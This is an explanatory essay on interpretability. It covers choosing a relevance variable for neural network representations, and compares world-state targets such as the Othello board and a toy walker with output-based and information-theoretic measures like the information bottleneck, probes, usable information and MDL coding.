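# Using the true state of the world to define what a neural network's representation should keep

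## What is a relevance variable, and how can the state of the world serve as one?

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes its output from them. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside these networks, want to know what information the activations carry and which part of it matters. To decide which part matters, they must first specify what the information should be about. A representation's relevance variable is the quantity it should carry information about, and everything else in the input counts as noise.

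One candidate for the relevance variable is the true state of the world behind the data. For example, a network trained on lists of moves in a board game never receives the board, but a researcher who knows the rules can reconstruct it from the moves and ask how much of it the activations carry. For images drawn by a program, the program's settings can serve as the relevance variable. In both cases, the variable is defined independently of the network, including its outputs and training objective.

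### Entropy and mutual information

The vocabulary for all this comes from information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Pinkard and Waller (2022), in *A visual introduction to information theory*, explain its basic quantities with marbles in an urn. If four colours are equally common, it takes two binary digits to record the colour of a draw, and the draw has an entropy of 2 bits. If half the marbles are blue, a quarter grey, an eighth yellow and an eighth green, one can save space by giving blue a shorter code than the rest, and the average drops to 1.75 bits. In general the entropy of a variable X is

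H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)),

which is both the average surprise of an outcome and the lower limit on the average length of a code that records outcomes without error.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Pinkard and Waller replace the marbles with objects that have both a shape and a colour, and suppose that an observer has only a black-and-white photograph of the object drawn. If every star in the urn is blue, a star in the photograph settles the colour. If shape and colour are independent, the photograph is no help with the colour at all, and the mutual information is zero. The measure is symmetric, it cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, and it registers any statistical dependence, where correlation registers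 only linear ones.

Only probabilities enter these formulas. A bit about the weather and a bit about a speck of dust on the lens weigh the same.

### The information bottleneck

Shannon deliberately left relevance out of his theory. *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) adds it, using speech as the main example. A speech recording has far more entropy than a transcript of its words, so one can compress it enormously if only the words matter. The existing theory of lossy compression required the user to supply a distortion function, a score for how bad each error is, and this choice already determined which features would be kept. Tishby and colleagues instead defined relevance using a second variable that occurs together with the signal.

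Write X for the input, Y for the relevance variable and T for the representation, which depends on X alone. The method looks for the encoding of X into T that minimises

I(T;X) − β I(T;Y).

The term I(T;X) is a cost, the amount of the input that T retains. The term I(T;Y) is the benefit, and β sets the rate of exchange between them. At β = 0 the best encoding sends every input to a single point. As β grows, the encoding keeps finer distinctions, but only those that bear on Y. One can see why from the form of the optimal encoding:

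p(t|x) = (p(t)/Z) · exp(−β D(x,t)).

Here Z makes the probabilities sum to one, and D(x,t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p(y|x) is from p(y|t). The input x affects the encoding only through p(y|x), the probabilities it gives to the values of Y. Two inputs with the same p(y|x) therefore receive the same encoding even if they look or sound different, and those differences are noise by definition.

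Y determines what counts as signal and what counts as noise. Suppose there are four equally likely recordings: Ann saying yes, Ann saying no, Bob saying yes and Bob saying no. The recording has 2 bits of entropy. If Y is the word, the best one-bit summary groups the recordings by word and holds nothing about who spoke. If Y is the speaker, it groups them by speaker instead and loses the word. Nothing in the sound favours either grouping. As Tishby and colleagues write, "The choice of additional variable determines the relevant components or features of the signal". They also take the joint distribution of X and Y as given, so their method finds what to keep for a chosen Y but doesn't determine which Y to choose.

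For large β, the bottleneck approaches an older idea from statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic. A summary T is sufficient for Y if it loses no information about Y, that is, if I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). Sufficiency alone is too easy to satisfy because, as *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) points out, the whole input is a sufficient summary of itself. A minimal sufficient statistic is the coarsest grouping of inputs that is still sufficient. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) notes that exact minimal sufficient statistics exist only for special families of distributions and treats the bottleneck as a way to approximate them for other distributions.

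*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (Chedid, 2026) gives an example in which an exact summary of the tosses of a coin exists. Someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it repeatedly. One coin gives A with probability 0.8, the other with probability 0.2. After the tosses AAB, the probability that the A-favouring coin was picked is 0.8, so the probability of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. ABA and BAA give the same probability, because only the number of As minus the number of Bs matters, not their order.

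The same number also determines the odds on which coin is being tossed, so someone who wants to predict the next toss would keep the same summary as someone who wants to identify the hidden coin. In other examples, the two summaries can differ.

### Three candidates for a sequence model

In supervised learning, each training example comes with a label, which can seem the obvious choice for Y. Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) make this choice in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*. For a network that sorts photographs by animal, the relevant information in a photograph is then any information about which animal it shows. A language model has no such labels. It receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, parts of words or moves in a game, and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

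Most language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A transformer gives each token a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings information into each position from other positions in the sequence. Each layer adds its results to a running vector at every position, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. The representation T will usually be this vector at one chosen layer and position.

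The obvious relevance variable for such a model is the next token. Chedid formulates this version of the bottleneck with the preceding text as X. It is practical because any text already contains its own next tokens, so nobody has to label anything. Chedid also shows how losing relevant information worsens prediction. Suppose two equally likely contexts call for opposite predictions, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two possible tokens in one context and 0.1 and 0.9 in the other. If the network maps both contexts to the same representation, the best remaining prediction is fifty-fifty, which increases the average prediction loss by about 0.37 nats (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). No later computation can recover the lost information. By the same reasoning, two contexts that call for the same prediction can share a representation without making prediction worse, however else they differ.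 A close variant uses the network's own output instead of the actual next token. Both are forms of output-based relevance, in which internal information counts as important to the extent that it affects or predicts the output.

Y can also be the whole future of the sequence, which still comes from the data. Physicists do something similar. The exact state of the fluids in a steam engine takes some 10²⁷ numbers to write down, but pressure and temperature are enough for most purposes. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) looks for such variables by keeping what predicts a system's later state and discarding the rest. For text or game moves, this would keep a distinction that doesn't affect the next token but will affect one ten tokens later.

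The state of the world is a different kind of candidate for the relevance variable, because it need not appear anywhere in the sequence. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room. A camera turns the room into an input, and a network turns the input into internal activations and then into motor commands. Separately, a modelling function maps the room to a much simpler description, the robot's position on a floor plan. The network contains this world model if a simple function of its activations gives the same position as the modelling function. In the language of the bottleneck, that position is Y.

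A person chose the modelling function, which discards the colour of the curtains and nearly everything else about the room. "The state of the world" in this sense is always a description of the world at some level of detail, and the researcher has to get its values from somewhere other than the network's training data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses a slightly different definition, a set of possible states and a rule that assigns one to each input. The input then determines the state, so I(X;Y) is at its maximum before the network has computed anything, which makes it harder to measure what the network has added.

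For images, the state of the world can be the hidden variables that produced the picture. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) describes data as the product of hidden variables and defines learning a world model as approximately recovering those variables from the data. When the hidden variables are independent settings, they are called generative factors. Suppose a program draws one white object on a black background, picking one of three shapes, one of four sizes, one of eight columns and one of eight rows, each at random and independently. It can draw 768 different pictures, so the four settings together have about 9.6 bits of entropy, although a picture of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 pixel values. A researcher who uses these factors as Y measures how much information a representation carries about shape, size and position. If the program also scattered random grey specks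 over the background, the specks would be noise under this Y unless the researcher listed them as factors.

### Othello, a world that fits in a table

Much of the evidence on world-state targets comes from Othello, because its state is small and exact, and the record of a game does not include it. The rules below come from the World Othello Federation's *Official rules for the game Othello*, and the notation comes from *Rules and notation*, the opening chapter of a guide for players. Two players, Black and White, place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Letters a to h name the columns from left to right, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows from top to bottom. The game starts with black discs on d5 and e4 and white discs on d4 and e5, and Black moves first.

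On each turn, a player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The opponent's discs in every such line flip to the player's colour. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither player can move.

Here is a short opening:

| Move | Discs that flip | Black discs afterwards | White discs afterwards |
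|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | d5, e4 | d4, e5 |
| Black f5 | e5 | d5, e4, e5, f5 | d4 |
| White f6 | e5 | d5, e4, f5 | d4, e5, f6 |
| Black e6 | e5 | d5, e4, e5, e6, f5 | d4, f6 |
| White f4 | e4, f5 | d5, e5, e6 | d4, e4, f4, f5, f6 |

The written record of this game is just "f5 f6 e6 f4". These moves determine the board completely, since anyone who knows the rules can replay them, but the record doesn't include the flips. The disc on e5 changes colour on each of the first three moves, even though e5 does not appear in the record.

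In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of this kind. It has eight layers and a vector of 512 numbers at each position in the sequence. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc (the four central squares are full from the start). The tokens do not show who moved, and passes have no token, so the network cannot assume that the players always alternate. It received only the moves, not the rules or the board, and learned to predict the next move. The paper labels rows with letters, so its square names differ from the standard ones.

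All three candidates for Y exist in this setting. After the moves f5 f6 e6, White has exactly two legal moves, d6 and f4. The next-token target is which of these White plays next, and a target based on the future covers the rest of the game. The world-state target is the content of all 64 squares.

### Judging a network that already exists

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) surveys two uses of a relevance variable Y. An engineer can build the bottleneck into training, which then penalizes the network for each bit it retains about X and rewards it for information about Y. Because this training shapes the representation to fit Y, finding Y there afterwards is expected. Alternatively, a researcher can take a network trained in the ordinary way, leave its weights unchanged, and use Y to measure what its layers contain.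 The state of the world usually serves as Y in this second way. Othello-GPT, for example, was trained to predict moves, and researchers used the board state only when they examined the finished network.

Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed measuring individual layers this way. In a network where each layer receives only the output of the layer before, information about Y that one layer loses cannot reappear in a later one, so one can follow I(T;Y) and I(T;X) from input to output. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, applied the idea to language models, with the text that follows as Y. During training, the representations of a seven-billion-parameter model first gained information about the following text and then lost information about the preceding text. Most long contexts occur only once in a corpus, so the main results condition on single tokens, which makes the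 estimates coarse.

Conklin and colleagues also describe a dispute over whether networks generally compress in this way and whether they need to in order to perform well on new data. A researcher who only wants a standard to measure networks against doesn't need to settle that dispute. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists the two ways a trained network can fall short of the ideal: discarding relevant information or retaining irrelevant information. Y determines which information is relevant. If Othello-GPT retains the colour of a disc that has no bearing on the next move, it is keeping irrelevant information when Y is the next token, but relevant information when Y is the state of the board.

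In practice, researchers rarely compute I(T;Y) for a board directly. Instead they train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the variable of interest from the activations, such as whether e5 is black, white or empty. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene on the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. An early example, which Li and colleagues retell in their 2025 paper on world models, is a network that predicted the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. The network wrote negative reviews when the experimenters fixed that neuron at zero and positive reviews when they fixed it at one.

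The rules of Othello determine how changing a disc should change the legal moves. After f5 f6 e6, the disc on e5 is black. Suppose a researcher alters the network's activations until the probe reads e5 as white, with every other square unchanged. White would then have six legal moves instead of two, because c5, e3, e7 and g5 would each trap a black disc against e5. If the network computes its predictions from the board that the probe reads, those four squares should become likely next moves, even though the list of moves in its input has not changed.

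## What does a world-state target capture that an output-based one misses?

The intervention on e5 measures how a piece of internal information affects the moves that the network predicts. A researcher could judge the information by this effect alone, without referring to the board. This standard, called output-based relevance, is the main alternative to a world-state target, and for many purposes it is the better choice.

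### Measuring relevance by the output

Output-based relevance has two exact versions. The first uses the information bottleneck formula with the output as Y, so the relevance of a representation T is I(T;Y), the number of bits T carries about an output such as the next token. Computing this exactly requires the best possible prediction of Y from T, which nobody can calculate for a large network. Nguyen and Choi (2017), in *Layer-wise Learning of Stochastic Neural Networks with Information Bottleneck*, use the network's remaining layers to predict Y instead. Those layers can't beat the best possible prediction, so the result is a lower bound on I(T;Y). It leaves out any information that the later layers fail to turn into better predictions.

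The second version measures a change. Let p be the network's distribution over next tokens for some input, and let p̃ be its distribution after a researcher alters one component, for instance by setting it to zero. The importance of the component for that input is

D(p‖p̃) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/p̃(y)),

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, and one averages it over many inputs. Suppose an Othello network divides its probability equally among the legal moves. After f5 f6 e6, it gives d6 and f4 a probability of one half each. If an alteration makes it treat e5 as white, it gives one sixth to each of six moves, and the divergence is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. An alteration that leaves every prediction unchanged scores zero. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses this measure to check that the most active features in a language model matter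 for its output.

The two versions can give different results. A component may hold a copy of information that predicts the next token, but if no later layer reads that copy, removing it changes nothing. Later layers can also depend on a component from which a linear probe predicts the next token poorly. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (2026) examines language models that keep a record of the context in one stream and make predictions in another. Linear probes on the top layer of the record predict the next token with a loss of 4.8 to 5.4 nats, close to the 5.24 of a baseline that uses only the current token. The prediction stream, which reads from the record, reaches 3.5 to 3.7.

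Both versions need only the network and ordinary, unlabelled inputs, and nobody has to decide what the inputs are about. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can simplify the description of a network. The paper studies sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers usually train these to reproduce the activations as closely as possible. Braun and colleagues instead passed the rewritten activations through the rest of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and penalised any divergence from its original predictions. At one middle layer, the usual autoencoder needed about 69 active features per token and the new one about 28, with nearly the same small loss of prediction accuracy. So many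 of the features in the usual autoencoder's dictionary helped to reproduce activations but had little effect on the output.

Measuring the output also guards against confusing what a probe can read with what the network uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help with the task. In one type of network, a probe still read the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training sentences had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of this information came from word vectors learned in earlier training. In a version with mixed tenses, starting with random word vectors instead reduced the probe's accuracy from 82.5% to 61.4%.

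*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a network's representation and measured the damage to its behaviour. How well a probe could read the property did not correlate with how much the task depended on it. Likewise, finding the state of the world with a probe does not by itself show that the network uses it.

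### A walker on five positions

A small invented world, from a family of them in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, shows what an output-based target can leave out. A walker starts at the left end of a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5. At each step it moves one position left, moves one position right or stays in place, and emits the token L, R or "stay" to match. It chooses with equal probability among the legal moves, and it can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5. A network receives the tokens and learns to predict the next one. As in Othello, the tokens don't give the state directly, but it can be worked out from them.

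In the long run, the walker spends 2/13 of its time at each end and 3/13 at each of the three inner positions. These proportions are stable because the traffic between neighbours balances: the step from 1 to 2 makes up 2/13 × 1/2 = 1/13 of all steps, and the step from 2 to 1 makes up 3/13 × 1/3 = 1/13. The entropy of the position is therefore

2 · (2/13) · log₂(13/2) + 3 · (3/13) · log₂(13/3) ≈ 2.30 bits.

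Now let Y be the next token. Position 1 allows stay and R, position 5 allows L and stay, and each inner position allows all three tokens with a probability of one third. To predict the next token as well as possible, one needs to know only whether the walker is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. This grouping is the next-token partition, which puts together all world states with the same legal next tokens. It carries

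2 · (2/13) · log₂(13/2) + (9/13) · log₂(13/9) ≈ 1.20 bits.

The other 1.10 bits say which inner position the walker occupies, and a next-token target counts them as noise. (The token that the walker then emits reveals much less, only about 0.17 bits about the position, because the choice is mostly random. The 1.20 bits are the size of the smallest summary that preserves all of those 0.17.)

Predicting the next two tokens requires distinguishing positions 2, 3 and 4. From position 2 the walker can't emit L twice in a row, from position 4 it can't emit R twice in a row, and from position 3 all nine pairs are possible. If Y is the next two tokens, the smallest sufficient summary is therefore the position itself, with its full 2.30 bits.

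The same thing happens on the first move of Othello. Black can open with f5 or e6, and each resulting board has a disc where the other has an empty square. White has the same three legal replies to both (d6, f4 and f6), so the next-token partition merges the two boards. But if White replies f6, Black can then play c4, d3, e6 or f7 on the first board, and c4, d3, f5 or g6 on the second. In games between skilled players, the partition can also merge boards that call for different predictions, since good players may favour different moves from the same legal set. This doesn't happen in the walker's world, where the same legal tokens always have the same probabilities.

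### Information that later steps need

A network trained on sequences has to predict every token. Some distinctions, like the one between positions 2 and 3, don't affect the next token but do affect later ones. Suppose a predictor remembers only that the walker is at an inner position, and the walker then moves left. The predictor can't tell whether the walker is now at 1, 2 or 3, so its best prediction gives another L a probability of 2/9, even though L is illegal from position 1. Forgetting the exact position raises the average loss on that prediction by 0.15 bits. If the network needs this distinction, a target that treats it as noise leaves out something important.

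This argument may fail for transformers. A recurrent network would have to store the position because it carries all its information forward in one vector. A transformer can use all the earlier tokens to recount the moves at every step, so it might predict perfectly even if no vector holds more than its own next token requires. Experiments are needed to find out whether transformers compute information before they have to use it.

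*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two explanations for why a transformer's activations contain information about the future. Under pre-caching, the network computes something at one position that doesn't help with the present prediction but helps with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, it computes only what helps with the present prediction, and this happens to help later as well. A next-token target already counts the second kind of information as signal, so it misses only the pre-cached kind.

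To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Ordinarily, an error at the fortieth token can adjust the computation at the tenth if the later position read activations from the earlier one. Their "myopic training" blocked these adjustments. Later positions could still read earlier activations, but training shaped each position's computation only for its own prediction. Any resulting loss of accuracy measures how much pre-caching helps.

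The first experiment used an artificial task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. At each step, a small transformer received a random number x and a switch. With the switch off, the correct answer was x. With the switch on, it was the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The efficient method is to compute each sine as its number arrives, in case a later step needs it. The ordinary transformer learned to do this even when the switch was on at only 1% of steps, so that about nine in ten of the sines were never needed. Its loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 after myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes could read the sine of the current number from the transformer's first layer. The probes could not have computed the sine from x themselves, because sin(10x) has almost no linear relation to x.

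The effect was much smaller on real text. Wu and colleagues trained networks with GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design on 4.6 million passages, cut to 64 tokens each. Ordinary training reached a loss of 3.28, myopic training reached 3.40, and a network without access to earlier positions reached only 5.33. The myopic network kept about 94% of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare information for later positions. Another network, trained only to predict the immediate next token while using past activations from the ordinary network, reached 3.26. Preparing for later positions therefore raised the ordinary network's loss at the current position by only 0.02. In tests on models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching became more important as the models grew.

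Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap with the same kind of training. On simple children's stories, very small transformers reached a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. The amount of preparation evidently depends on the text and the network, so the gap won't always be 0.12. Rofin and colleagues also describe another way for a network to acquire information that its next prediction doesn't need. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs at others, where it may be useless.

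Defenders of output-based relevance have a good answer to all this, which is to look further ahead. Rofin and colleagues do so themselves. They alter a feature at position i and measure the divergence d_j in the prediction of every later token j. The ratio

Q = Σ_{j>i+1} d_j / d_{i+1}

compares the feature's effect on later predictions with its effect on the next one. The version that measures information extends in the same way. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, estimate how much a model's activations before it answers reveal about its later computations, and find that the horizon depends on the task. When the task requires a longer horizon, the activations retain information about tokens beyond the next one.

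With a long enough horizon, an output-based target also counts all five of the walker's positions as relevant, without anyone having to specify the line the walker moves along. The same is true of the two Othello boards. Later steps and states with the same legal moves therefore count only against a target that stops at the next token, and they give a world-state target no advantage in principle. In practice, the world state is still a convenient shorthand. For example, there are 28,821 legal ten-token continuations from position 3, and the position summarises the probabilities of all of them in a single number from 1 to 5.

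### A standard outside the network

Suppose interventions have confirmed that a network predicts the walker's moves from an internal code for its position. After a certain sequence of moves, the code is 3 while the walker is at 2. The next prediction is still perfect, because both positions allow the same tokens. If the walker moves right, the code becomes 4 and the walker is at 3, and the prediction is still perfect. The error shows up in the predictions only when the walker reaches position 1 or 4, which takes three moves on average. At position 1, the network assigns a probability of one third to L, which is illegal there.

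If Y is the true position, the code is wrong from the start. The form of output-based relevance that measures change cannot detect this error, because it compares against the network's own original output. Changing the code from 3 to 2 would alter some later predictions, which shows that the code matters, but the measure would be the same whichever value is correct. A network with a badly mistaken map of its world can therefore score exactly as well as one with an accurate map.

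One could reply that the tokens themselves are an outside standard. A network that gives illegal moves a high probability has a high prediction loss, so a mistake in its representation will raise the loss once it affects the outputs. If part of the representation never affects any output, it is just an unused pattern in the activations, and it is hard to see why an error there should count as a mistake.

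An output-based target is enough for someone who cares only about the network's original task, but people put trained networks to new uses, which may depend on details the original outputs did not. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* takes networks that have learned to predict Othello moves and gives them new tasks, such as reporting whether black or white has more discs. The answer depends on every square, including those with no bearing on the legal moves, so a wrong colour that was harmless for predicting moves can now produce a wrong answer. It therefore matters whether trained networks keep the whole board or only the next-token partition, and several experiments have tested this.

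### A faulty picture or a faulty use of it

Suppose an Othello network predicts g5 after f5 f6 e6. The move is illegal because e5 is black, but it would be legal if e5 were white. If the probe reads e5 as white, the network has computed the wrong board and predicted a move that is legal on that board, so the fault is in the computation that tracks flips. If the probe reads every square correctly, including e5, the fault is in the computation that applies the rules to the board, which needs a different repair.

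A list of illegal moves can't separate these cases, though output-based methods can do more than list errors. A researcher can copy activations from a run in which the network predicted correctly into one in which it didn't, and see which copy repairs the prediction. This locates the fault without reference to the board. But explaining what was wrong with the vector found this way requires some description of what it should have contained. The method also needs a visible error to start from. If the network represents the wrong board, but that board has the same legal moves as the true one, the next prediction won't reveal the mistake.

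The world-state diagnosis depends on the accuracy of the probe. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes trained to read from a language model whether a statement is true. These probes did badly on negated statements, which suggests that they had learned something that only correlated with truth in their training examples. A probe for e5 could fail in the same way, and a researcher would then misjudge whether the network had represented the square wrongly or misused a correct representation. Researchers can guard against this by intervening on what the probe reads and checking that the predicted moves change accordingly, which is an output-based test. To tell the two errors apart, they therefore need the true state to define what the network should represent and the output to show that the network uses that representation. The same holds for language models whose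 answers contradict what a probe reads from their activations.

### When the world state asks for too much

If we add a lamp beside the walker that is on half the time, at random, and never affects a token, a full description of the state takes 3.30 bits, 2.30 for the position and 1 for the lamp. The tokens carry no information about the lamp, so predicting them doesn't require it, and no representation computed from them can encode it. A network with perfect predictions and a perfect code for the position would still score only 2.30 out of 3.30, or about 70%. The missing 30% is a fault in the target. One can correct for it by comparing I(T;Y) with I(X;Y), the information the input contains about the state, instead of with the entropy of the whole state.

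The correction doesn't settle every case. Suppose a second lamp switches on or off each time the walker stays in place. Anyone who knows its starting state can work out its current state by counting the stay tokens, so the input contains the full bit. But no later token depends on the lamp, so training doesn't reward the network for tracking it. Similarly, in Othello, the discs that flip on the last move can't affect any later token, but they can still decide who wins, since the winner is the player with more discs. Whether a network falls short by ignoring them depends on what someone wants from it, which can't be determined from the training data.

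The table sorts the distinctions in the walker's world by what each target counts as signal.

| Distinction | Next token | Whole future | Position | Position and both lamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end, right end or between | signal | signal | signal | signal |
| Which inner position | noise | signal | signal | signal |
| Lamp that switches at each stay | noise | noise | noise | signal |
| Lamp that is random | noise | noise | noise | signal, but impossible to learn |
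| Which path led to the present position | noise | noise | noise | noise |

The last two columns differ only in what the analyst chose to include in the world state. Position and the whole future agree in every row, but only because this walker has no habits or plans that its position leaves out.

A language model may have plans, and a world-state target can miss them. For example, the rhyme a model plans for the end of its next line of verse isn't part of the scene the poem describes. If Y is the scene, the planned rhyme counts as noise, even though it would be very useful for predicting the text. An output-based measure with a long horizon would count it as information to keep. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for such plans in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They added a vector to the activations at the end of a couplet's first line, which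 changed both the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words leading up to it. In one case, the line ended in "light" instead of "sing".

Other experiments have found less planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, redirected the rhyme about 40% of the time in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but the words before the new rhyme led up to it no better than the original words did. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) reports that intervening at the line break had no effect on the rhyme across 8,640 lines from small open models, and concludes that these models choose the rhyme only when they output it. The disagreement may be partly due to where the researchers intervened, because Maar and colleagues got their consistent results at the last word of the line, just before the break.

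## How can one measure information about a state that the input already determines?

A researcher who has chosen the board as the relevance variable still has to measure how much information about it a network's activations carry. The bottleneck formula uses mutual information, which is the same here for almost every representation because the moves of an Othello game determine the board. This includes many representations that nobody would describe as containing a board.

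### Why a list of moves scores as well as a board

Write X for the moves, S for the board and T for a representation computed from X. The moves leave no uncertainty about the board, so H(S|X) = 0 and

I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X) = H(S).

The bare list of moves already has the highest possible score. The data-processing inequality adds that no computation on X can increase its information about S. To derive it, split the information that X and T jointly carry about S in two ways:

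I(X,T;S) = I(X;S) + I(T;S|X) = I(T;S) + I(X;S|T).

Since T depends on X alone, it adds no information about S once X is known, so I(T;S|X) = 0. The chain rule then gives I(X;S) = I(T;S) + I(X;S|T). The last term can't be negative, so I(T;S) ≤ I(X;S). If the moves can also be recovered from T, then X is a function of T, and the same argument with X and T exchanged gives I(X;S) ≤ I(T;S). The two quantities are then equal, and both equal H(S) because X determines S.

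This conclusion requires only that different lists of moves produce different values of T. A reversed or encrypted copy of the list meets this requirement. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) applied the argument to BERT, a 2018 language model. They assumed that BERT never gives the same vector to two different words in context, and concluded that its vectors contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself.

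Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of that assumption for transformers that predict the next token. If the starting weights are random and the components are smooth functions, then with probability one, any two different inputs produce different vectors at the last position. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. In billions of comparisons across six language models, no two inputs produced the same vector. There are exceptions, such as when someone gives two tokens identical embeddings by hand or rounds the activations coarsely. The theorem also covers networks before any training, so even in an untrained transformer that reads Othello moves, the mutual information between the activations and the board state is H(S). Measuring mutual information can therefore show that a network has lost part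 of the board, but not that it has worked the board out.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

One repair is to limit who does the reading. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a family V of permitted decoders, each of which turns T into probabilities for the values of S. The uncertainty that remains after seeing T is the lowest average loss that any decoder in the family achieves:

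H_V(S|T) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(S|T)].

H_V(S) is the same quantity for decoders that receive no input, and the usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(T→S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S|T).

The family of decoders, V, must allow a decoder to ignore its input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the decoder's input can increase usable information.

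Suppose that each of two moves may flip a disc, and that the input records each move as 1 for a flip and 0 for no flip. The disc ends in its original colour after 00 or 11, and in the other colour after 01 or 10. If all four records are equally likely, the final colour has an entropy of 1 bit and the record determines it. Now let V be the set of linear decoders, which convert a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. The best linear decoder for these two inputs always gives each colour a probability of one half, so the usable information is zero. If a network computes a third number, equal to 1 when exactly one flip took place and 0 otherwise, a linear decoder can read the colour from that number. The usable information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information is 1 bit throughout.

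Xu and colleagues make the same point with decryption. An encrypted message and its plain text carry the same mutual information about the sender's plans, but only the plain text helps a reader with limited time. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, which learned board games from their rules without any human games. The rules and the learning procedure are short, so by the classical measures the trained network contains almost no information, although it plays better than any person. They argue that deterministic computation does create information for an observer with limited computing power. Working out a board position from the moves is a computation of this kind.

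Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to estimate when the variables are high-dimensional. Xu and colleagues prove that for a suitably limited family of decoders, the error typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of examples. In practice, the decoder is a probe, and its loss on new examples estimates H_V(S|T).

### The cost of learning to read a square

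A large enough probe can learn to replay the game from the moves, and its accuracy is then weak evidence about the network. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, therefore measure the effort needed to reach a given accuracy. They imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the labels in as few bits as possible. If the activations have a simple relation to the labels, both parties soon learn it, and the remaining labels take few bits to send.

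In the version called the online code, the two agree in advance on a type of probe and on how to train it. The sender transmits a first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks that end at t₁, t₂ and so on up to n, the total length is

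L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ+1 to tᵢ₊₁ | activations),

where pᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels.

For example, the square e5 is never empty, so K = 2 and an uncompressed label takes 1 bit. The invented numbers below compare two representations, A and B, over 800 positions. In A, a single direction gives the colour of e5. B is a scrambled copy of the moves. Both determine the moves, so they have the same mutual information with the board.

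| Labels sent | Probe trained on | Cost with A | Cost with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 100 × 1 = 100 bits | 100 × 1 = 100 bits |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 100 × 0.30 = 30 bits | 100 × 0.95 = 95 bits |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 200 × 0.15 = 30 bits | 200 × 0.80 = 160 bits |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 400 × 0.05 = 20 bits | 400 × 0.40 = 160 bits |
| Total | | 180 bits | 515 bits |

Without a probe, encoding the labels would take 800 bits. Suppose that after training on all 800 labels, both probes fit them equally well, at 0.03 bits per label or 24 bits in total. Comparing the finished probes would show no difference between A and B. The online code also includes the bits needed for learning, 156 for A and 491 for B.

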